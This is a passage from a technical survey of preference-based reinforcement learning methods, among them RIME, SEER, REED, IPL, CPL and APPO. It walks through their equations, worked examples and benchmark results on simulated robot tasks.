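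RIME trains the reward model during pre-training to predict the novelty reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The agent trains on the same rescaled reward, so the Q-network and the reward model roughly agree when labelling starts, and RIME can keep both. This avoids starting with an untrained Q-network, though the agreement doesn't reflect human preferences, because no one has compared anything yet. In tests on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk with 30% of labels wrong, the warm start led to a smaller drop in performance and a faster recovery.

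RIME also screens the labels, using the probability $p$ that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. It keeps a label if $-\ln p$ is below a threshold:

$$-\ln\rho + \tfrac12\rho + \beta s.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels RIME trusted at the previous update, and $s$ measures how much the mismatch between labels and predictions varies. The weight $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the screening becomes stricter. If $\rho = 0.1$, the first two terms add up to 2.35, which corresponds to $p$ of about 9.5%. RIME reverses a label if $p$ is below one in 1,000, and drops labels that are neither trusted nor reversed.

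This procedure is somewhat circular, because the reward model is used to screen the labels that will train it. An early error in the model can cause correct labels to be rejected. Cheng and colleagues therefore expected screening to depend on a good starting point, and they tested the two separately. The figures below are averages over five runs and show return for Walker-walk and percentage success for Button Press, the robot-arm task.

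| | Walker-walk, 10% wrong | Walker-walk, 30% wrong | Button Press, 10% wrong | Button Press, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93 | 22 |
| With warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93 | 26 |
| With screening only | 688 | 457 | 97 | 65 |
| RIME (both) | 909 | 741 | 99.9 | 80 |

On Walker-walk with 30% of labels wrong, screening and the warm start each did little alone but together added about 300 points. The agents had only 1,000 labels for this task, compared with 20,000 for Button Press, where screening worked fairly well without the warm start. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 140 to 190 points on the harder Walker-walk setting. RIME didn't help on Cheetah-run, where it averaged 602 over five error rates and PEBBLE averaged 605.

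Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward function. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

### SEER: a conservative value estimate

Even when its rewards are up to date, an off-policy learner, like an offline one, can overestimate the values of actions that are missing from its data. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, proposed SEER, which adds a second value estimate based only on recorded actions:

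$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal A(s')} \hat Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The set $\mathcal A(s')$ contains the actions the agent has already taken in $s'$, and $\hat p$ is the observed frequency of each next state. If actions are continuous, the same one hardly ever recurs, so SEER uses another network with a soft maximum. It then penalises the main policy for departing from the policy that $\hat Q$ favours. The idea is similar to Implicit Q-learning.

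Like PEBBLE, SEER relabels its buffer whenever the reward model changes. In tasks with discrete actions, it also updates $\hat Q$ in reverse order, from later states to earlier ones. In the corridor example, one backward pass would carry the new reward to the start.

Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, $\hat Q$ converges to a value no higher than the optimal $Q$ for the same reward function, and equal to it if the data include every action in every state. The estimate is therefore conservative about actions the agent hasn't tried, but if the reward model overrates a recorded step, $\hat Q$ will inherit the error.

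The SEER paper checked for overestimation by training agents on Cheetah-run and comparing the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted return from following the current policy. The estimates were too high during training, and SEER's penalty reduced the excess. This comparison is more direct evidence about the value function than a success rate, though it covers only one task. The paper's description doesn't specify whether the returns used the learned reward or the true one. If they used the true one, some of the excess may have come from the reward model.

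SEER also smooths the labels, treating each choice as 95% certain. The best-fitting difference in return for a single pair is then $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, which stops the rewards from growing without limit, as they can with error-free labels. Bai and colleagues found that smoothing improved performance unless it was too strong.

Smoothing doesn't seem to help much with wrong labels. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, found only marginal gains from it when PEBBLE learned from a teacher that made mistakes. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with 30% of labels wrong, adding smoothing to PEBBLE changed the Walker-walk return from 431 to 425. SEER's online tests used labels that always matched the true reward, so smoothing could help there only by reducing overfitting to a small number of labels.

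With 100 such labels on Cheetah-run, SEER reached 96% of the best performance. In offline tests with human labels, it averaged 58.7 on four tasks where a simulated robot navigates a maze, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary reward model and 58.8 for Implicit Q-learning with the true rewards. On four robot-arm tasks, SEER scored 77.0, slightly below Inverse Preference Learning's 79.3. The reward model stays fixed in offline learning, so the offline results support the conservative estimate in general but don't show that it helps when rewards change.

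### REED: steadier reward estimates

The value function would need less correction if the reward model changed less with each update. Reducing these changes is one aim of *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022). In its method, REED, the reward network converts a state and action into a vector and learns to predict the next state from it. This part trains on every step in the buffer and needs no labels. A single linear layer then turns the vector into a reward, which is trained on the preference labels. Steps with similar outcomes should therefore get similar rewards, even if no one has compared them.

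*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to images. Both papers add REED to PEBBLE and measure the average return over all of training as a fraction of what SAC achieves with the true reward. With 50 labels, REED raised this fraction from 0.21 to 0.62–0.66 on Walker-walk and from 0.35 to 0.63–0.70 on Cheetah-run. The ranges cover two ways of training the next-state prediction. With 500 labels the gains were smaller, from 0.74 to 0.86–0.90 on Walker-walk and from 0.86 to 0.88–0.94 on Cheetah-run.

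The 2022 and 2024 papers differ on one result, the score of the better version of REED on Quadruped-walk with 50 labels. The 2022 paper gives 0.83. The results table in the 2024 paper gives 0.31, although the paper's abstract still has 83%. Both papers give 0.65 for the other version, and plain PEBBLE scored 0.38.

That other version pulls the prediction towards the vector for the actual next state. A network can satisfy this goal by giving every state the same vector. This often happened on the robot-arm tasks, where observations look much alike. In the more robust version, the network must pick the true next state out of a set of candidates. This raised the score on Button Press from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels, but made no difference with 10,000.

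In 2022, Metcalf and colleagues reported that REED seemed to reduce the variance of reward predictions from one refit to the next, but they listed stability as a subject for further work. The higher returns don't show whether REED makes the reward model more stable, because a model that was more accurate with few labels would also produce them, even if it changed just as much between refits.

### Training a new policy from scratch

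The online tests of these methods evaluate a reward model by the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the final reward model, trained a new policy from a random initialization and measured its return under the true reward. The Atari experiment with a frozen reward model had already shown that a new policy can fail, and they wanted to know why.

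An experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. Each setting produced ten reward models, and five new policies were trained on each model. Training the first policy for longer improved that policy but made the new policies worse.

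McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with a long training budget is already running well when it produces most of the segments for comparison. The labels then teach the reward model to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but little about the transition from bad to good. The first policy made that transition with help from earlier versions of the reward model, while a new policy has only the final version. In a simpler grid-like task, however, longer training did not noticeably increase the failures.

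The other experiment used a small world with an inner and an outer room, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first policies usually stayed in the inner room, so the data included little from the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some new policies did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

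Suppose the final reward model correctly gives 1 per step in the inner room but also gives 1.5 in an outer corner where the true reward is 0. The first agent never visits the corner, so its value function need not reflect the 1.5, and it stays inside. A new agent whose value function is exact for this reward model goes to the corner and earns no true reward. The first agent succeeds partly because its value function disagrees with the reward model about the corner, so its success doesn't show that the reward model is correct.

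Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in the two-room world. The networks rarely produce the same mistakenly high reward, so if one gives 1.5 and the other four give zero, the average is only 0.3. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as the one before it. The first policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the difference.

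A new policy could also fail because its training went badly, which is hard to rule out in HalfCheetah. In the two-room world, McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies directly from the reward model instead of training them, so those failures came from the reward model.

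## Inverse Preference Learning: reading the reward off the value function

A learner that fits a reward model and then a value function has two functions that can disagree. *Inverse Preference Learning* (IPL; Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) removes the reward model and trains the Q-function directly on people's choices. In the Bradley–Terry formula, IPL uses the induced reward, which is the reward that would make $Q$ exactly right.

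This substitution loses no information. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities from each state-action pair to the next. The Bellman equation is then $r = (I - \gamma P^\pi)Q$. Because $I - \gamma P^\pi$ is invertible when $\gamma$ is below 1, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and vice versa.

### The loss

Writing $r_Q(\sigma)$ for the sum of the induced rewards over a segment, IPL minimises

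$$L(Q) = -\sum \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_Q(\sigma^+) - r_Q(\sigma^-))}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big], \qquad r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss with $r_Q$ in place of $\hat r$. The second is a regulariser that penalises large induced rewards.

$V$ is a separate network. In the main version of IPL, it is trained towards an upper expectile of $Q$ over the recorded actions, as in Implicit Q-learning (IQL). A variant uses a soft maximum, $\alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}]$, where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. Training alternates between updating $Q$ and $V$, and advantage-weighted regression produces the policy. The first term of the loss uses only labelled pairs, but the regulariser and the updates of $V$ also use unlabelled recordings.

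The method includes a regulariser because the labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards, and any shift in that level also shifts $Q$. Hejna and Sadigh point out that $Q$ keeps rising as the algorithm improves its policy, so without a regulariser the algorithm may never converge. When they set $\lambda$ to zero, the average score over their eight main datasets fell from 79 to 38.

The regulariser sets the level by pulling the average induced reward towards zero, which is as arbitrary as normalising a reward model's outputs. It also spreads reward as evenly over the steps as the labels allow. Suppose the only comparison in the two-step task is Left against Right, and the difference in return is 0.5. The smallest rewards that produce this difference are 0.125 on each step of Left and −0.125 on each step of Right. The greedy policy still goes Left, but the regulariser, not the human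 preferences, determines how the reward is divided between the steps.

On a recorded step, the squared induced reward is $(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'))^2$, which is the squared TD error for a reward of zero. IPL therefore still does a kind of TD learning. Its default reward is zero, and the labelled comparisons push the induced reward away from zero.

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the best policy for the reward function that minimises the same regularised loss. The proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, exact fitting at each stage and a penalty on every entry in the table. In their experiments, they instead train neural networks in small alternating steps and apply the penalty only to recorded actions.

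### How well IPL works

The main test used eight offline datasets with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. Four come from simulated robots that hop or walk, and four from people operating a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. The table compares IPL with three versions of IQL, trained on the true rewards, on an ordinary reward model, and on Preference Transformer, a large network that uses a segment's history to score each step.

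| Dataset | True rewards | Reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 83.1 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 73.6 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replay | 73.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Walker, expert | 107.8 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift, skilled operators | 96.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift, mixed operators | 86.8 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Can, skilled operators | 74.5 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
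| Can, mixed operators | 56.3 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Mean | 81.5 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

IPL matched Preference Transformer on average with less than a tenth of the parameters. Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL did as well as or better than the ordinary reward model on six of the eight datasets, but this count includes near-ties, and IPL had the higher mean on only two. The average score with the reward model was higher than with the true rewards, possibly because Hejna and Sadigh tuned the reward model themselves and took the true-reward scores from an earlier paper.

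The IPL paper also emphasises that IPL's results vary less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2 for the reward model. Nearly all of this difference comes from the Hopper replay data, where the reward model's standard deviation was 35. Without that dataset, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the reward model.

A further test used error-free synthetic labels on five robot-arm tasks, with between 500 and 4,000 comparisons of 25-step segments. IPL had the higher mean success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of task and number of labels. With 4,000 labels, it succeeded 90% of the time at pressing a button, compared with 78% for the reward model, but only 66% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 71% for the reward model.

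Removing the reward network helped most when the networks were tiny. With about 14,000 parameters in total and 2,000 comparisons, IPL opened a drawer 99.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the reward-model method. But on the button task, the reward-model method with tiny networks did better than IPL at every number of comparisons tested.

### Agreement by construction

IPL has no separate reward model, so its value function can't misrepresent one. The replay buffer doesn't need to store rewards either, which avoids the problem of stored rewards going out of date.

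IPL's loss can also correct an error that doesn't show up in the TD error at the decision step. In the broken two-step task, $Q(\text{Left})$ was 0.3 because the estimate for the state after Left was stuck at 0.1. The induced returns are 0.3 for Left and 0.5 for Right, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives Left a 45% chance of being preferred. If people choose Left 62% of the time, as a true difference of 0.5 predicts, minimizing the loss raises $Q(\text{Left})$.

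But agreement by construction requires $V$ to be the value that $Q$ implies, and IPL only approximates this. Suppose $Q$ has reached the correct 0.8 for the step after Left, while the $V$ network still gives that state 0.1. With $Q(\text{Left}) = 0.3$, the computed rewards along Left are $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ and then 0.8. These rewards are correct and fit people's choices perfectly, but the greedy policy goes Right because $Q(\text{Right})$ is 0.5. The error of 0.7 is now the difference between $V$ and $Q$ in the state after Left.

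Once $V$ catches up, the computed rewards along Left become −0.5 and 0.8, the fit gets worse, and the loss starts to raise $Q(\text{Left})$. The implied reward has changed even though people's preferences haven't. Hejna and Sadigh call this kind of shifting "a core limitation" and suspect it is why IPL's performance often peaked before the end of training.

Hejna and Sadigh used an expectile of $\tau = 0.7$, so even a fully trained $V$ is not the maximum of $Q$. IPL therefore fits a reward to the choices on the assumption that future behaviour falls somewhere between the average recorded action and the best one. The policy that advantage-weighted regression then produces may not match that assumption. The earlier argument that the greedy trajectory has the highest induced return also fails, because it relied on $V$ being a maximum.

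Random transitions cause another error. The induced reward subtracts the average value of all the states that could come next, but each recorded step has only one next state. Suppose a step in one segment is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. Ignoring discounting, IPL computes a reward that is too high or too low by 1. This noise averages out in the gradient of a squared TD loss but not in that of the cross-entropy loss, because the logistic function is curved. In this example, IPL would estimate a true difference in return of 1 as about 1.2. The simulated robots in these tests move almost deterministically, so the results can't show how much this error matters in more random environments.

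Hejna and Sadigh argue that IPL avoids passing errors from a reward model to the Q-function. The one-to-one correspondence between the reward and the Q-function makes this doubtful, because an error in the induced reward affects $Q$ just as the same error in a separate reward model would. Fitting $Q$ directly might still lead to smaller reward errors.

### Preferences as judgements of regret

IPL assumes that people compare sums of rewards. If they judge by regret instead, as Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022, the probability of preferring one segment to another is

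$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A^*(\sigma^1) - A^*(\sigma^2))}}, \qquad A^*(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big].$$

Here $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the values under the best policy, and $A^*$ is the optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is $-A^*(\sigma)$. Without randomness or discounting, it equals $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - [r(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})]$, so it depends on the segment's start and end states as well as its rewards.

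Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes until it reaches an exit. Compare two clips of two steps each, one towards the exit and the other away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the ordinary model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. The clip towards the exit has no regret, while the other has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

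When outcomes depend on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible for tasks they don't know well.

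If people do judge this way, their choices are more informative. Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based choices identify the set of best policies, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments. This holds even if people never make mistakes, episodes vary in length and the discount factor is unknown. The top-ranked segments have zero regret and contain exactly the best actions. Choices based on summed reward don't guarantee this under any of these conditions, although the problem with the discount factor is specific to one-step segments.

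The two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of a task without randomness, because the difference in regret then equals the difference in return with the sign reversed.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

The regret formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with $A^*$ in place of the reward, so a reward model fitted to regret-based choices estimates $A^*$. IPL's induced reward also estimates $A^*$ when it is fitted to these choices.

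If the estimate of $A^*$ is perfect, mistaking it for the reward doesn't change the best policy. In the two-step task, $A^*$ is 0 for Left, −0.5 for Right and 0 for the second steps. Using these values as rewards gives a return of 0 for Left and −0.5 for Right, so Left is still better. Using $A^*$ as the reward is potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, and it puts all the information needed to choose an action into the immediate reward.

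In 2023, Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning in 100 small grid worlds and found that it improved faster with an estimated $A^*$ as the reward than with the true reward.

An imperfect estimate of $A^*$ can create a loop with positive total reward, even if it ranks the actions correctly in every state. In the task with the exit, $A^*$ is 0 for a step towards the exit and −2 for a step away. If the estimate is too high by 1.2 everywhere, these become 1.2 and −0.8. Picking the higher-valued action still leads straight to the exit. But an undiscounted agent that receives these values as rewards earns 0.4 each time it steps away and back, so it does best by pacing back and forth forever.

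Knox and colleagues tested whether such loops explain when the mistake matters. In 90 grid worlds, they compared treating the estimate as a reward with picking the action that has the highest estimated advantage. If the most rewarding loop has a positive total, an agent that treats the estimate as a reward will never finish, which is bad in tasks that should end and good in tasks that should continue. A negative total has the opposite effect. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and this rule predicted the better one in 73 of those.

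Letting clips continue past the end of an episode moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero but didn't remove the bias. Subtracting the highest estimate in each state made the two uses perform identically. Knox and colleagues still advise against that correction because it could change the best policy if people judged by summed reward.

IPL's regulariser may make the problem worse. It pulls the average induced reward towards zero, whereas the optimal advantage has a maximum of zero, so its average is negative whenever the data include mistakes. If people judge by regret, the regulariser tends to push the rewards up, which favours longer episodes. IPL's discounting limits the effect, and the bias could help on the hopping and walking tasks, where an episode ends early if the robot falls.

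### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, took the regret model as their starting point and removed the value function as well. Their method, CPL, trains only a policy. It relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus of $-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to each reward to keep the policy random. In this setting the best policy satisfies $\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, so

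$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

Substituting this into the regret model, with discounting, gives the loss

$$L_{\text{CPL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S^+ - S^-)}}\right], \qquad S^{\pm} = \sum_{t}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^{\pm}\mid s_t^{\pm}).$$

The plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected segments. Suppose two one-step segments start in the same state and $\alpha = 1$. A policy that takes the chosen action 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time then implies an 80% chance of the recorded preference. If there is only one step and the formula measures the policy against a reference policy, the loss becomes that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Hejna and Sadigh derived DPO as a special case of IPL.

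For any policy $\hat\pi$, $\alpha\log\hat\pi$ is the optimal advantage for some reward, which is not true of every function of states and actions. One such reward is $\alpha\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ itself. With the randomness bonus, a policy $\pi$ then earns $-\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ on average in each state, which is zero if the two policies are the same and negative otherwise. The best policy for this reward is therefore $\hat\pi$, and the optimal advantage is $\alpha\log\hat\pi$. Hejna and colleagues call such an advantage function consistent.

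As a corollary, a reward function and its optimal advantage have the same best policy in maximum-entropy learning. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for some reward $r$, then $\alpha\log\hat\pi$ is the optimal advantage for $r$, and the same argument shows that $\hat\pi$ is also the best policy when that advantage is used as the reward. This extends Knox and colleagues' result for perfect estimates to policies that are deliberately random.

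A policy's action probabilities must add up to 1, so CPL can't shift all its estimated advantages up by a constant. This keeps the advantages consistent with some reward function, but it guarantees little about whether that function reflects what people want, because every policy, including one that chooses at random, is the best one for some reward function.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy for people's true reward if people judge by regret and comparisons are unlimited. With finite data, many policies can fit equally well. For example, a state might have three actions, of which people have compared only the first two and split evenly between them. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then give the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even though the second policy mostly takes an action nobody has judged. CPL therefore multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a number below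 1, which lowers the loss for policies that give recorded actions a higher probability.

The main experiment used six robot-arm tasks and recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. A well-trained agent provided synthetic regret-based labels for 64-step segments. The main baseline was IQL with an ordinary reward model. With 20,000 segments and one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when it had direct access to the state, but the results were about even when it learned from images. With 2,500 segments and labels for every possible pair, CPL beat the baseline on four of the six image tasks and tied on another. It trained about 1.6 times as fast as the baseline.

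The labels followed the model of preferences that CPL assumes, which gave it an advantage. Hejna and colleagues reply that regret-based labels should help the baseline too, since an optimal advantage makes a good reward. Four datasets with human labels gave a mixed picture:

| | Reward model with IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
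| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL's largest lead over the reward model was on the Hopper expert data, but it shrinks to 6 points if we use the score of 103.0 that Hejna and Sadigh got from their own reward model. CPL did worst on the Walker replay data. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preference labels for that data don't follow the regret model, because a single person provided them using rules planned in advance.

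### Reasons to keep a reward model

To train CPL from so few human labels, Hejna and colleagues first trained another network to predict people's choices, then used it to label many more pairs of segments from the unlabelled recordings. This network is a separate model of people's preferences, though not a reward model in the usual sense, because it scores whole segments rather than single steps. An ordinary reward model can likewise label any number of recorded steps. IPL can also use unlabelled steps, but only through its default reward of zero and what its network generalises from the labelled steps.

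A reward model can also remain useful when the environment changes. Suppose someone blocks the shortest route to the exit. A reward of −1 per step is still right, and a planner can use it to find the new best route. The old optimal advantages still favour the blocked route, as does a policy trained with CPL. Knox and colleagues mention that learning a reward function can generalise better to changed environments. One could extract the reward induced by IPL and train a new value function on it, but this would work only to the extent that the induced reward approximates a true reward rather than an advantage.

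A separate reward model is also easier to inspect. Developers can test it on held-out comparisons, or freeze it and train a new policy on it, as McKinney and colleagues did. They can also check where it disagrees with the value function. With IPL, they can test the induced reward on new comparisons, but a bad result could come from either $Q$ or $V$, and a good result doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the example where $V$ lagged behind $Q$, the computed rewards were exactly right, but the greedy policy still went the wrong way.

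Removing the reward model saves little computation for simulated robots, since Kang and Oh trained one in less than a minute. Hejna and Sadigh note that the saving could matter more for language models, whose reward models are very large.

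## APPO: matching return differences under a pessimistic value function

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) protects an offline learner only from overestimating the value of actions missing from the dataset. It still uses the reward model's output uncorrected at every recorded step, including rare steps that nobody compared, and an overestimate there will push the policy towards behaviour that is rare in the dataset.

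Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes. It took the main road in 49.5% of the recordings, a side road in 49.5% and a shortcut in 1%. The reward model gives these routes returns of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2. Many comparisons support the gap between the two roads, but the shortcut's return of 1.2 is close to a guess. A policy that maximises the learned return will always take the shortcut.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

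The usual remedy is pessimism, also called conservatism, which means judging each policy by the worst result that is still consistent with the data. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to preferences by solving

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{r \in \mathcal R(\mathcal D),\; P \in \mathcal P(\mathcal D)} \big( V^\pi_{r,P}(s_1) - V^\mu_{r}(s_1) \big).$$

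Here $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. The confidence set $\mathcal R(\mathcal D)$ contains every candidate reward function whose loss on the preference labels is within a constant $\zeta$ of the best fit, and $\mathcal P(\mathcal D)$ is a similar set of models of how states change.

Subtracting $V^\mu$ cancels the level of the rewards, which the labels don't determine. It also means that if the dynamics are known, the policy $\mu$ scores zero under every reward, so the selected policy scores at least zero. The selected policy is therefore at least as good as the recorded behaviour, as long as the true reward is in the set.

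In the example, suppose the plausible rewards rate the main road 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the side road and give the shortcut anything from 0 to 2. In the worst case, always taking the main road is about 0.2 better than the average recording, while always taking the shortcut is about 0.8 worse, so the max–min rule avoids the shortcut.

One can do this by hand for three routes. When the models are neural networks, the confidence set contains every setting of the weights that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and nobody knows how to search it reliably. The worst reward and dynamics also depend on the policy, so the search has to be repeated for every policy considered. Kang and Oh call the problem computationally infeasible.

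### A penalty instead of a confidence set

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hard limits of the confidence set with a penalty. Their method, APPO, starts from a game between a policy and a reward function:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi \big(V^\pi_{r^\pi} - V^\mu_{r^\pi}\big), \qquad r^\pi \in \arg\min_r \big(V^\pi_r - V^\mu_r + \lambda\,\mathcal E(r;\hat r)\big).$$

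For each policy, the inner problem looks for a reward function that makes the policy look bad compared with the recorded behaviour. The penalty $\mathcal E$ limits how far this function can depart from the fitted reward model $\hat r$:

$$\mathcal E(r;\hat r) = \mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big[\big|\{r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\} - \{\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\}\big|\Big].$$

This is the average gap between the return differences that the two functions assign to a pair of trajectories, so it enforces return-difference consistency but does not constrain single steps. Computing it requires such pairs but no labels, because $\hat r$ supplies the target.

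A more obvious penalty would be the increase in preference loss when $r$ replaces $\hat r$. Kang and Oh rejected it because they can't prove their guarantee with it unless that loss also carries the extra multiplier that an exact treatment of the confidence set would introduce.

### Replacing the reward with a value function

Solving the game directly would require running each new policy to estimate $V^\pi_r$, which an offline learner can't do. Kang and Oh get round this with a standard identity, the performance difference lemma:

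$$V^\pi_r(s_1) - V^\mu_r(s_1) = \sum_h \mathbb E_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\mu}\big[Q^\pi_r(s_h,\pi) - Q^\pi_r(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions. The right-hand side needs only recorded states. In the two-step task, let the policy go Left and let half the recordings go each way. The policy earns 1.0 and the recordings average 0.75, a lead of 0.25. On the right-hand side, the recorded action falls short by 0 half the time and by 0.5 the other half, which also averages 0.25.

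The identity still contains both a reward and its Q-function. APPO therefore searches over candidate Q-functions $f$ and computes the reward from $f$, using the policy-type induced reward

$$r^\pi_f(s,a) = f(s,a) - \mathbb E\big[f(s',\pi)\big].$$

By construction, $f$ is the exact Q-function of $\pi$ for this reward, so there is no separate step to evaluate the policy. In round $t$, with the current policy $\pi^t$, the full objective is

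$$f^t \in \arg\min_f\; \sum_h \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[f(s_h,\pi^t) - f(s_h,a_h)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb E_{(\tau^0,\tau^1)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\{r^{\pi^t}_f(\tau^0)-r^{\pi^t}_f(\tau^1)\} - \{\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\}\big|\Big].$$

The first term lowers the values of the actions that the policy prefers and raises those of the recorded actions. The second keeps the differences in return implied by $f$ close to the reward model's. Each round ends by shifting the policy towards actions that still have high values, $\pi^{t+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi^t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f^t(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. The theoretical version returns an equal mixture of the policies from all $T$ rounds and uses a fitted model of the dynamics to compute the expectation over $s'$. The practical version uses the recorded next state in place of that expectation.

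### The guarantee

Kang and Oh's theorem covers trajectories drawn independently from $\mu$ and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. It assumes that the candidate reward functions and dynamics models include the true ones, and that the candidate value functions include the exact Q-function of every policy for every candidate reward. It also assumes that the data cover the best policy $\pi^\star$ at the level of whole trajectories:

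$$C_{TR} = \sup_\tau \frac{d^{\pi^\star}(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)} < \infty,$$

where $d^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under $\pi$. If $\lambda$ is somewhat larger than $C_{TR}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the shortfall in true return is at most of order

$$\frac{\kappa\, C_{TR}\sqrt{H\ell_r}}{\sqrt M} + \frac{RH\sqrt{\max\{HT\ell_f,\ \ell_P\}}}{\sqrt N} + \frac{RH\sqrt{\ell_a}}{\sqrt T}.$$

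There are $M$ labelled pairs and $N$ unlabelled ones. Each trajectory has $H$ steps and a return of at most $R$. The remaining factors are logarithms that depend on the number of candidate reward functions ($\ell_r = \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$), value functions ($\ell_f = \log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)$), dynamics models ($\ell_P = \log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)$) and actions ($\ell_a = \log|\mathcal A|$). The first term comes from error in the reward model, the second from estimating the objective on finite data, and the third from stopping after $T$ rounds.

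Bringing the shortfall below $\varepsilon$ requires a number of labelled pairs that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and a number of unlabelled trajectories that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The fourth power arises because $T$ is in the numerator of the second term and must also grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. $T$ is in the numerator because each policy depends on all the value functions fitted before it, so the estimates have to hold for every sequence of value functions that could have occurred.

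Zhan and colleagues' method needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples of each kind of data, but it relies on the intractable search. Kang and Oh match that rate for labels, which are usually the more expensive kind. Their theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best $f$ in each round, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee.

### Covering trajectories and covering steps

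Ordinary offline learning can succeed with weaker coverage, which requires only that each step the best policy takes occurs often enough in the data. The stepwise coefficient $C_{ST}$ is the largest ratio of the two policies' probabilities for any state and action at a given time. It never exceeds $C_{TR}$, because the ratio for one step is an average over the trajectories that pass through it.

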